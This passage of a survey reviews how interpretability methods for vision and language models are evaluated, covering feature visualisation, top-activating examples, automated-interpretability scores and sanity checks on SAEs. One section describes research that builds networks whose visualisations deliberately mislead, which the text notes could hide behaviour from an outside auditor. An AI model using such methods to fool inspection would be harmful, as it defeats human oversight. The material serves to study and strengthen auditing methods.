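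They then tested the score on new units from GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and had 236 people judge them. The score predicted averages of 0.99 for the high group in both networks, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. People's results were close to these predictions, and the results for randomly chosen units fell in between. The correlation on the new units was 0.85, though choosing units from the two ends of the scale tends to raise a correlation.

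Researchers tested the score by stating a prediction for new units before anyone judged them. The result is strong evidence that the score can replace people on this task, for photographs like those in ImageNet. Coherence scores for topics were rarely tested this way.

Averages over whole networks can still hide poor results for single units, as they did with topics. When the researchers replaced DreamSim with two older similarity measures, the correlations for whole networks hardly changed, but those for single units fell to about 0.70 and 0.50.

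The score made much larger comparisons possible. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. They estimate that using people instead would cost over a billion dollars. GoogLeNet had the highest average score. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The 2023 study found no such relationship when it used photographs as references, but it compared only nine networks.

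The score measures how well the strongest and weakest images can be told apart, and its most obvious weakness is that this can be easy for uninteresting reasons. An untrained ResNet-50 already scores above chance, apparently because its units respond to colour. In the experiment that followed one through training, the average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes appear first and later give way to more complex ones. People can therefore find a high-scoring unit easy to predict but learn little from it about how the network recognises objects.

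Optimising for the score could also make it less trustworthy. DreamSim's similarity ratings agree with people's on ordinary images, but a network trained to score well might find images that only DreamSim rates as similar. The researchers warn that this could encourage models that score very well but whose inner workings remain obscure.

In a first exploratory test, they also used the score to compare units in a vision network with the features of two kinds of SAE trained on it. They found no systematic difference. This is a reason not to assume that SAE features in vision models are easier to interpret than the network's own units, but no people judged the SAE features.

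*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) converts a unit's example images into vectors that represent their meaning. It uses these vectors to compute, among other things, how clear the examples' common theme is and whether they contain several distinct themes. It also includes user studies to check whether these measures match what people perceive.

### Networks built to mislead

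Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's synthetic picture can be completely unrelated to the photographs that excite it. They started with a GoogLeNet unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a detector E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture made by feature visualisation. It was right 99.49% of the time. Finally, they added a unit A:

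A = max(0, D − k × E) + max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic picture, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the units' pictures show the *Mona Lisa*. In ResNet-50, they used a second method that doesn't need a detector. Synthetic pictures usually activate units much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay inactive except at such extreme activations. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

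A company could use such tricks to hide something from an outside auditor, but few networks will contain them, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. They chose units in the last layer, where each unit is known to represent one class, such as cats. For every earlier layer, they tested whether the synthetic "cat" picture activated the same units as photographs of cats. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that those layers processed a synthetic "cat" picture and a photograph of a cat about as differently as photographs of two different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

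From this, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Participants in the 2020 experiment used the pictures to predict responses to photographs well above chance, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that the pictures contain no useful information. But the finding is good evidence against treating a picture as a record of the steps by which the network recognises a cat. The researchers recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim, and always together with other methods.

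### What the extremes can guarantee

Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a unit most, and sometimes also the one that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for an unknown neural network, these two extremes guarantee almost nothing about the unit's activation on other inputs.

A made-up example with only two pixels shows why. Each pixel has a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and two units respond as follows:

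unit 1 = 0.9 × first pixel + 0.1 × second pixel

unit 2 = 0.1 × first pixel + 0.9 × second pixel

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. Perfect feature visualisation would therefore produce identical pictures for them. But if the first pixel is white and the second is black, unit 1's activation is 0.9 and unit 2's is 0.1. A person who has seen only the pictures can't tell whether a unit's activation for this input will be closer to its maximum or its minimum.

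The general proof covers any method of predicting a unit's activations from its two extreme inputs and their activations. For every unit, there is another with the same extremes on which the method will be wrong, for some input, by at least half of the unit's range. Someone who ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint of the range will never be wrong by more than that. The result holds even if the person predicting knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. Reliable prediction requires much stronger knowledge, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

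This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often people will be wrong about real units. The experiments are better evidence of that. In them, people predicted extreme photographs fairly well from synthetic pictures but did little better than chance on slightly less extreme ones. The same logic applies to real photographs, because nine strong and nine weak examples don't determine a unit's response to a million others.

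### Reproducing a target with sliders

*Generative models* work in the opposite direction from classifiers, turning a short list of numbers into an image. Researchers call a model *disentangled* if each number, or dimension, controls one meaningful property of the image, such as size. The usual evidence that a model is disentangled is again a set of hand-picked examples or an automatic score.

A *latent traversal* is a row of images in which one of a model's dimensions changes while the others stay fixed. It may show a square growing, but the same dimension could also rotate the shape when the other dimensions have different values. A *disentanglement score* measures how well a model's dimensions match the true factors behind the images. Those factors must be known, which usually means using artificial data. One standard collection, dSprites, contains small black-and-white images that vary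 only in shape, rotation, size, horizontal position and vertical position.

Ross, Chen and colleagues instead gave people control of the dimensions in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). A participant sees a starting image and a target image, both produced by the model, and adjusts sliders or other controls until the first is close enough to the second. The program records every movement. The researchers expected that people could sometimes succeed by trial and error, but would be faster and more reliable if they understood what the controls did.

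They compared the slider task with a more conventional one, in which people look at sample images and guess the value of a single hidden dimension. They tested both tasks on dSprites and a collection of simple curves, using models whose dimensions matched the true factors and models known to mix factors. The slider task distinguished the two kinds of model much more reliably. Small studies in which participants thought aloud agreed with the measured results.

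They then used a collection of handwritten digits, for which disentanglement scores can't be calculated because nobody knows the true factors. The results suggest that methods which improve disentanglement on artificial data also make models easier for people to understand on real data. This supports the automatic scores, which their developers hadn't tested on people.

The slider task is practical for a model with five dimensions, but nobody could use it to explore thousands of SAE features. Its results also depend on how close the two images have to be and how the program measures closeness. Ross and colleagues chose both through small trials on each dataset and recommend repeating the trials for any new one.

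## What do a feature's strongest examples leave out?

To interpret a neuron or SAE feature in a language model, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and read the ten or twenty passages on which the unit is most active. Nobody picks these top-activating examples by hand, but they show only the unit's highest activations in one collection of text.

### The rest of the range

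Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages. Of these, 500 are about tennis, with activations spread evenly from 6 to 10. The other 9,500 are about many other subjects, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 6. The 500 strongest examples are all about tennis, so someone who reads the top 20 will call this a tennis feature, although 95% of the passages that activate it are about something else.

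Weak activations add up to most of this feature's activity. The tennis passages have an average activation of 8 and a total of 4,000, while the others have an average of 3 and a total of 28,500. Tennis therefore accounts for only about 12% of the total.

Real features can be much cleaner than this. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a very small language model and found a feature that responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the model's training tokens are Arabic, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature are. The share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Most of the feature's activity, weighted by activation, comes from Arabic text, so "Arabic script" is a good name for it even though most of its weakest activations are on other text. The researchers say they cherry-picked this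 feature because it is easy to analyse. They also warn that many neurons with several meanings seem to have only one if people look just at the strongest examples.

### A neuron with three meanings

A feature's strongest examples also depend on the collection of text searched. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, which represents each sentence as 768 numbers in its final layer. They treated each number as a neuron. The sentences came from four collections: questions posted on Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

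The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The question-answering passages that activated it most began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the strongest examples from novels, characters took things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear theme and had no reason to doubt it.

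To see how common such themes were, the researchers made sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the strongest examples for a randomly chosen neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), or random sentences. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were strongest examples or random sentences.

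| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's strongest examples | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| A random direction's strongest examples | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| The collection at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. The result for random directions is more worrying, because if an arbitrary mixture of neurons looks as meaningful as a single neuron, a theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is very weak evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent that theme.

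Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so they lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, but this doesn't mean that the shared trait increases along that direction. What the ten sentences have in common also depends on the collection they are drawn from.

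The researchers tested both parts of this explanation. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, so the collections do occupy different regions. The top sentences also resembled close neighbours more when people had seen a pattern in them. Those sets scored 0.026 on average, compared with 0.010 for sets without a pattern. This difference is statistically significant and supports the explanation, but it doesn't settle the question because both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1.

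A few odd sentences also appear on many top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top activations. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these questions. They also attribute the illusion to differences in how readily annotators saw patterns, since one found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

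Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections. For each neuron, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. In about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common as activation rose in all four collections, or steadily less common in all four, which would almost never happen by chance. This method uses the whole range of activation, and it found consistent meanings that could easily be missed in a list of ten sentences.

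The study covers one model from 2018, mostly its final layer, and predates the use of SAEs on language models, so it doesn't show how often SAE features change their apparent meaning between collections. Still, its results are a good reason to check any interpretation based on one collection against a second.

### Two kinds of error

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be wrong. One of their examples is a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, with the explanation "days of the week":

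| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron is active on text that doesn't fit the explanation | It responds to "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on" | Look at weaker examples and other collections |
| The neuron is inactive on text that fits the explanation | It misses days of the week that don't follow "on" | Find or write new texts that fit the explanation |

A neuron whose top-activating examples are phrases like "on Tuesday" may depend on the word "on", which is easy to overlook in such a list. The list is a poor place to check whether an explanation like "days of the week" is too broad, because it leaves out every text on which the neuron stays inactive.

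The explanations came from Steven Bills and colleagues, who had used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons and scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. To look for text that fit an explanation but didn't activate the neuron, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each one in a sentence. To look for text that activated the neuron but didn't fit the explanation, they searched a large corpus for text that activated it and had the language model decide whether the text fit. They then checked the results by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous sentences.

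On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fit their explanations, and 50% of the texts that activated the neurons fit the explanations. The study calls the first figure precision and the second recall because it grades the explanation. Grading the neuron as a detector would swap the names. A combined measure, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with neurons at random. The explanations are therefore informative, but anyone who relied on them would often be wrong.

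A neuron with the explanation "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to words like "drastic" and "major". Among 100 explanations with unexpected activity, at least six missed that the neuron also responded to opposites. More often, the unexpected texts shared a theme unrelated to the explanation.

An explanation can be half wrong and still get a high score, because Bills and colleagues' test used five of a neuron's strongest examples and five random texts. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". The score will suffer only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

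The test by Huang and colleagues is strict because it counts any activation above zero, however faint, as activity. Vague wording is also a problem. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. The researchers excluded ambiguous sentences, but deciding which sentences are ambiguous takes judgement.

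They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some of its neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The researchers tried such replacements in tasks like naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense, and compared three ways of choosing the neurons:

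- by the score of the explanation
- by how closely the neuron's activity followed the relevant words
- at random

In most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones, while those chosen by their measured activity had far more. So the model contained groups of neurons that influenced the answers, but the explanations did a poor job of identifying them. The researchers also found no task in which replacing a single neuron was enough, so single neurons may be the wrong thing to explain.

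### Features that miss texts they should catch

SAE features might do better than neurons, because the purpose of an SAE is to separate meanings that neurons mix. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably such features respond to new texts that resemble their examples:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, namely the ten strongest and five others, with a preference for stronger ones.
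2. Show them to a language model and have it write ten new texts with the same shared traits.
3. Count how many of the new texts activate the feature. This share is the feature's *sensitivity*.

The language model never sees a written explanation of the feature. If it did, a bad explanation and an unreliable feature would produce the same result. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a case in which the explanation was at fault. The website Neuronpedia described a feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit this description didn't activate it at all. Texts written to fit a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. The paper uses this example to promote its own method of writing explanations, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

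Tian and colleagues examined 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features had high sensitivity. Among them, 1,347 also had an automated-interpretability score of at least 0.9, which normally counts as very good. Some of these still missed many of the new texts:

| Sensitivity | Features | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or lower | 82 | 6.1% |
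| 0.2 or lower | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

A feature with a sensitivity of zero responded to none of its ten new texts. For three of the eight such features, the researchers suspect that the texts were at fault, because they began with the words that should have activated the feature, and a feature's activity can depend on preceding words. Across the whole study, about 30% of the new texts had at most five tokens before the target word. These texts failed to activate their feature more often than others did, but most of them still activated it.

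Only 6% of interpretable features have poor sensitivity, so the paper overstates the problem when it calls them "many". But a researcher who wants to use one particular feature, for example to monitor a model for harmful requests, can't tell from its score whether it belongs to that 6%.

It's unlikely that most of the new texts failed to activate a feature because they didn't resemble the old ones. People compared each of 102 texts with a feature's examples, without knowing where the text came from. They judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. However, the second group had only 24 texts, and at least one of the judges was also an author.

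The bigger limitation is that Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that often stopped responding when they shortened its examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features they looked at in SAEs with a million features. The results therefore cover common features that need little context.

Rare features may be less reliable. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested whether rare features that are active on a text stay active on a paraphrase of it. They did so in 69% of cases in the baseline SAE and in 75.5% with a modified method. But the rate of activation on paraphrases of unrelated texts also rose, from 45% to 51%. The gap between related and unrelated texts therefore barely grew, from about 24 percentage points to 25.

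Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs got larger, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, probably because specialised features sometimes activate in place of general ones. A "maths" feature may be inactive on a text about algebra because the SAE has a separate "algebra" feature. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar with their Arabic feature. It did not activate on five examples of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature was active on all five. The SAE still had the information, but someone who looked only at the first feature would have missed it.

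### Sampling across the range

Bricken and colleagues had relied mostly on the strongest examples in earlier work and wanted to avoid that weakness. They divided the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals, drew examples from each, and judged how well those examples fit their interpretation of the feature.

For the made-up tennis feature, six of the 11 intervals would contain no tennis, four would contain only tennis and one would contain both. Anyone who saw all 11 would reject the name "tennis". They might still overestimate the share of active passages that are about tennis, because the four tennis-only intervals make up 36% of the display but contain less than 5% of those passages. To estimate the share, a researcher has to weight each interval by the number of passages in it.

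The drawback is the amount of work. One of the authors, Adam Jermyn, blindly scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The SAE had 3,636 features suitable for analysis, so scoring every interval of each would have taken about 40,000 judgements. With only one judge, agreement between judges also couldn't be measured.

The features did well even with weaker examples included. Their median score was 12 out of 14, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The interpretations fit the stronger intervals better than the weaker ones. Scores that include weaker examples are much better evidence than a list of top examples, at least for a model with a single layer.

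Many researchers still use the method that takes fewer resources. For example, van der Ben and colleagues (2026) generated explanations from the ten sentences that most strongly activated a feature, then tested those explanations with ten random sentences that did not activate it.

Random inactive sentences make an easy test of an explanation, because they rarely have anything to do with the feature. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a feature that responds to words such as "search", "looking" and "quest". The feature stayed inactive on several other occurrences of such words in the same passages. A careful reader could notice this, but a test with random inactive sentences would probably miss it, because few of them contain a word about searching. The paper suggests testing explanations on inactive examples chosen to be close in meaning to the active ones.

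## Do automatic scores of language-model features match human judgement, and what else can raise them?

Spending one minute on each of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would take a person about 65 years without a break. Researchers therefore leave most of this inspection to language models and rely on automated-interpretability scores.

### From examples to a score

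Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure behind these scores, which they applied to neurons:

1. Collect texts on which a unit is strongly active and mark the active tokens.
2. Have a language model, the *explainer*, summarise what the marked tokens have in common.
3. Give the explanation and some further texts to a second language model, the *scorer*, which predicts the unit's activity.
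4. Compare the predictions with the unit's real activity.

Their version of steps 3 and 4 is called *simulation*. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues added two versions that need less compute, *detection* and *fuzzing*, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How active the unit is on every token | Correlation with the real activations |
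| Detection | Whether the unit is active anywhere in a text | Balanced accuracy |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation | Balanced accuracy |

As an example of simulation, suppose a feature has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0 on the five tokens "the round table was cheap". If the scorer predicts 0, 10, 2, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.98. If it predicts 10 for both "round" and "table" and 0 for the rest, the correlation falls to 0.61. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change either correlation, because only their pattern matters.

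*Balanced accuracy* gives active and inactive texts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active texts answered "yes" + share of inactive texts answered "no")

If a test has 20 active texts and five inactive ones, a scorer that labels every text active is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Some researchers use plain accuracy or a related measure instead of balanced accuracy.

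*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a complete detection test. The explanation is that a feature responds to "words describing round or circular shapes including round circular rounded and cylindrical". The scorer sees 15 short texts and lists those where it expects the feature to be active. Five of them mention round things, such as a "circular polished silver bezel" and a drawing with "two big round holes". A sixth is about the "eleventh round" of a racing series. Suppose the feature responds to the five shapes but not to the race. A scorer that lists all six texts is right about every active text and nine of the ten inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95.

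In a fuzzing test, a researcher would mark "circular" in the text about the bezel and an arbitrary word in one of the inactive texts. The right answer would be "yes" for "circular" and "no" for the arbitrary word. Fuzzing therefore also tests whether the explanation identifies the right words within a text.

The three scores penalise the same mistakes to different degrees. EleutherAI, the research group behind detection and fuzzing, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. EleutherAI considers simulation biased towards recall, which favours the broad explanation. If few of the test texts contain "stop" in any other context, the broad explanation will cause few errors.

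### People against the first language-model explanations

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate explanations, and the contractors did better than the language models at both. In its announcement of the study (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024), OpenAI acknowledged that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than people did, and that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, larger language models were better at predicting activity from an explanation, but human evaluators still rated them below human performance.

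A low score from 2023 therefore has at least three possible causes. The neuron may have no clear meaning, the explainer may have missed the meaning, or the scorer may have failed to apply a good explanation. So low scores alone don't show that people couldn't understand a network's neurons.

High scores need checking too. Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of high-scoring neurons and found many errors. Researchers have since compared newer scorers with people, and the results look better.

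### A match rate of 97% and a correlation of 0.74

Jin and colleagues proposed a new way of training SAEs and used GPT-5-mini as the scorer to compare it with older methods. To check GPT-5-mini, they had three people repeat the process for 30 features. For each feature, each person read its examples, wrote an explanation, and predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 new texts, for a total of 450 predictions per person.

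| Annotator | Predictions that differed from GPT-5-mini's | Match rate | Correlation between feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 15 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 11 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 12 | 97.3% | 0.74 |

The match rate looks nearly perfect, but the correlation doesn't. Both figures can be correct because they measure different things, and a match rate is easy to inflate.

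Suppose a person and a language model each predict which of 100 texts activate a feature that is active on only a few of them. Each picks five texts, and three of their picks are the same. They disagree about four texts, so their answers match on 96% of the texts. The correlation between their answers is only about 0.58, because they agree on three of the seven texts that either of them picked. Two judges who each picked five texts at random would still match on about 90% of the texts, since both would answer "no" to nearly all of them.

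Another problem with the correlation in the table is that it compares the scores of whole features, which are close together. Jin and colleagues report average scores between 0.88 and 0.92 for five kinds of SAE, so about 14 of the 15 answers for a typical feature are right. One different answer changes a feature's score by 0.067, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of those averages. A dozen disagreements can therefore reorder many features. The correlation also depends on which features the disagreements affect, which is why it was higher for the third annotator than for the first, even though the third had more disagreements.

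This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can replace a person in predicting whether a text fits an explanation, but weaker evidence that the scores rank features as people would, because there were only 30 features. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9.

The check also does not show that small differences between SAEs are real. Jin and colleagues trained four of the five kinds five times each. All four had average scores of 0.930 or 0.931, with variation between runs of 0.005 to 0.012, so this score does not distinguish them.

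The researchers also rescored all the SAEs with GPT-5, and its scores correlated with GPT-5-mini's at 0.81 to 0.94. Two models from the same company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with human judgement.

### A blinded check of 40 features

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, score a different kind of explanation, one meant to describe both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the model's output. For example, a feature might be active on words about cats and make the model more likely to write "cute" and "lovely". A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation connects what activates the feature to its effect on the output, and a rating of 4 or more counts as a pass.

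Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the explanations of 40 features without seeing the automatic ratings or each other's. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the automatic ones. The researchers agreed with the language model on whether an explanation passed for 38 and 37 of the 40 features.

Blinding makes this check more trustworthy because the score couldn't influence the researchers. But the result applies only to this rating. Liu and colleagues use a separate score for what activates a feature, and their human check didn't cover it, so the result can't validate detection or fuzzing.

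They also had a second language model, from another company, repeat the ratings for a larger set of features, and it agreed with the original model on 80% of the pass decisions. This suggests that agreement above 90% may not hold for every set of features. It doesn't show that people agree with the original model more than another language model does, because the samples differ.

### An intruder test without explanations

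Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to scoring features through explanations. Such a score reflects the quality of the explanation as well as that of the feature, and using it means assuming that a feature must have a meaning someone can state briefly in words. Paulo and Belrose instead count a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively tell texts that activate it from texts that don't.

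Their test adapts word intrusion:

1. Divide the texts that activate a feature into ten groups by strength and pick one group at random.
2. Draw four texts of 32 tokens from that group and highlight the active tokens.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one, and highlight random tokens in it.
4. Ask a person or a language model to find the intruder.

The test covers weak activations as well as strong ones, so it avoids the main weakness of a list of top-activating examples. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

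The researchers did the test themselves on 56 features from four SAEs they had trained on a small language model, SmolLM2. They found 65% of the intruders on average, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest group. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%. Most of these features therefore made some sense to people across their range, though intruders were harder to find among the weaker examples.

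Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model, took the same test. Its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's accuracy. People usually scored higher than the model. Paulo and Belrose consider this reassuring because it suggests the model wasn't succeeding by finding convoluted patterns that people can't see.

They also compared several automatic scores with people's accuracy on the intruder test. The last column gives an estimate, again assuming bell curves, of how often a score and people would agree on which of two features is clearer.

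| Automatic score | Correlation with people's intruder accuracy | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder test by Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 82% |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 74% |
| Detection | 0.50 | 67% |
| Similarity of the texts' vectors | 0.48 | 66% |

(The 0.84 is an ordinary correlation and the 0.85 a rank correlation.)

Fuzzing and detection scores are clearly related to human judgement, but a researcher who used detection to choose the clearer of two features would be wrong about a third of the time. Detection may do worse than fuzzing because the scorer isn't shown which tokens are active. According to Paulo and Belrose, the vector method has the same weakness, because it measures whether texts that activate a feature are similar as a whole and gives too little weight to the active word.

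The comparison favours the language model's intruder score because it comes from the same task that people did. The human judges also invented the test, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts for most features. Two of them judged a smaller set of 40 features, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.87, but Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69. Results from outside judges would be more convincing.

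The scores also depend on the language model used. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders, and its correlation with people was 0.64. A poor result from a weak model is therefore limited evidence about the features.

### Scores of partly random SAEs

Agreement with human judgement shows that a score isn't arbitrary. Researchers have also asked whether the score falls when they remove what an SAE or a language model has learned.

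In the main comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) let the SAE's encoder learn freely but restricted its decoder. Each feature direction in the decoder began at random and could turn no more than about 37 degrees from where it started. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be much more than 37 degrees from any particular direction the language model might use.

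GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations for 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE, using up to 15 strong examples per feature. The scorer then judged 50 active and 50 inactive texts for each feature. The partly random SAEs averaged 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. Some of the partly random features had sensible explanations, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

This result is less surprising given that the score depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and it had learned normally. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder at random values and let the decoder learn, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

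*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* includes an SAE that had learned nothing. It scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. These scores depend on learning, but they barely change when an SAE's directions are nearly random.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They gave transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, random parameters in several ways and trained SAEs on their activations. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly to SAEs trained on real language models.

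| Random part | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearly all of the SAE's decoder | 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training |
| The SAE's encoder | About 30% of features above 0.7 |
| The whole SAE | 0.54 to 0.55, close to chance |
| The language model, with a trained SAE | Often similar to a trained language model |

One interpretation of these results is that the score is too lenient, because even a vague explanation can separate texts that activate a feature from random ones. This fits the earlier findings that high-scoring explanations are often partly wrong and that some high-scoring features fail to activate on texts where they should.

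On the other reading, the score is right and the features do have patterns that a person could name. An untrained transformer still gives every word its own numbers, so an SAE trained on those numbers could plausibly learn a feature for "round". A person could easily name that feature, although the transformer has learned nothing about shapes. Annotators in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues also usually saw patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT.

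Both readings are probably partly true. The low scores for random encoders and untrained SAEs suggest that not just any feature can score highly, which favours the second reading. But Korznikov and colleagues examined only the highest-scoring features by eye, so their check doesn't show how many of the partly random ones people would find clear. A blind human test of randomly chosen features from both kinds of SAE would help decide.

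On either reading, a high score can't show that the language model has learned a concept or uses it. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has found "learned, computationally relevant features". They recommend always reporting scores for randomised models too, and measuring how abstract the features are. A feature for a single word is much less informative about what a model has learned than one for a general idea.

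The gap may also be small because the trained SAEs are poor, rather than because the score is flawed. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE they trained on this data found only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they reconstructed the activations fairly well. If trained SAEs miss most of the directions in their data, a partly random SAE doesn't have to be very good to match them.

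The interpretability scores come from a single training run of each SAE, so the difference of 0.03 is imprecise. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

Researchers can also raise scores by searching for features that score well. Bills and colleagues searched one layer of GPT-2 XL for directions, or mixtures of neurons, with high simulation scores. According to the Bau Lab notes, the directions they found averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. The directions may be much clearer than the neurons, but because the search targeted high scores, the score alone can't show that people would find them clearer.

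### A rule that ignores the explanation

A high score shows that an explanation is good only if the test is hard to pass without the explanation. Chen (2026) reports in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a single-author preprint, that some widely used tests fail this condition.

The website Neuronpedia stores fuzzing tests for many SAE features. For each feature of GPT-2 small that Chen examined, a test has 20 texts in which the feature is active and five in which it is inactive. Neuronpedia's software cuts each active text to 17 tokens around the point where the feature is most active. As a result, the feature was most active on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active texts for 500 random features.

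Chen tried a rule that uses neither the explanation nor the words. It answers "yes" if the ninth token has a mark and "no" if it doesn't. Over 1,001 stored tests, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

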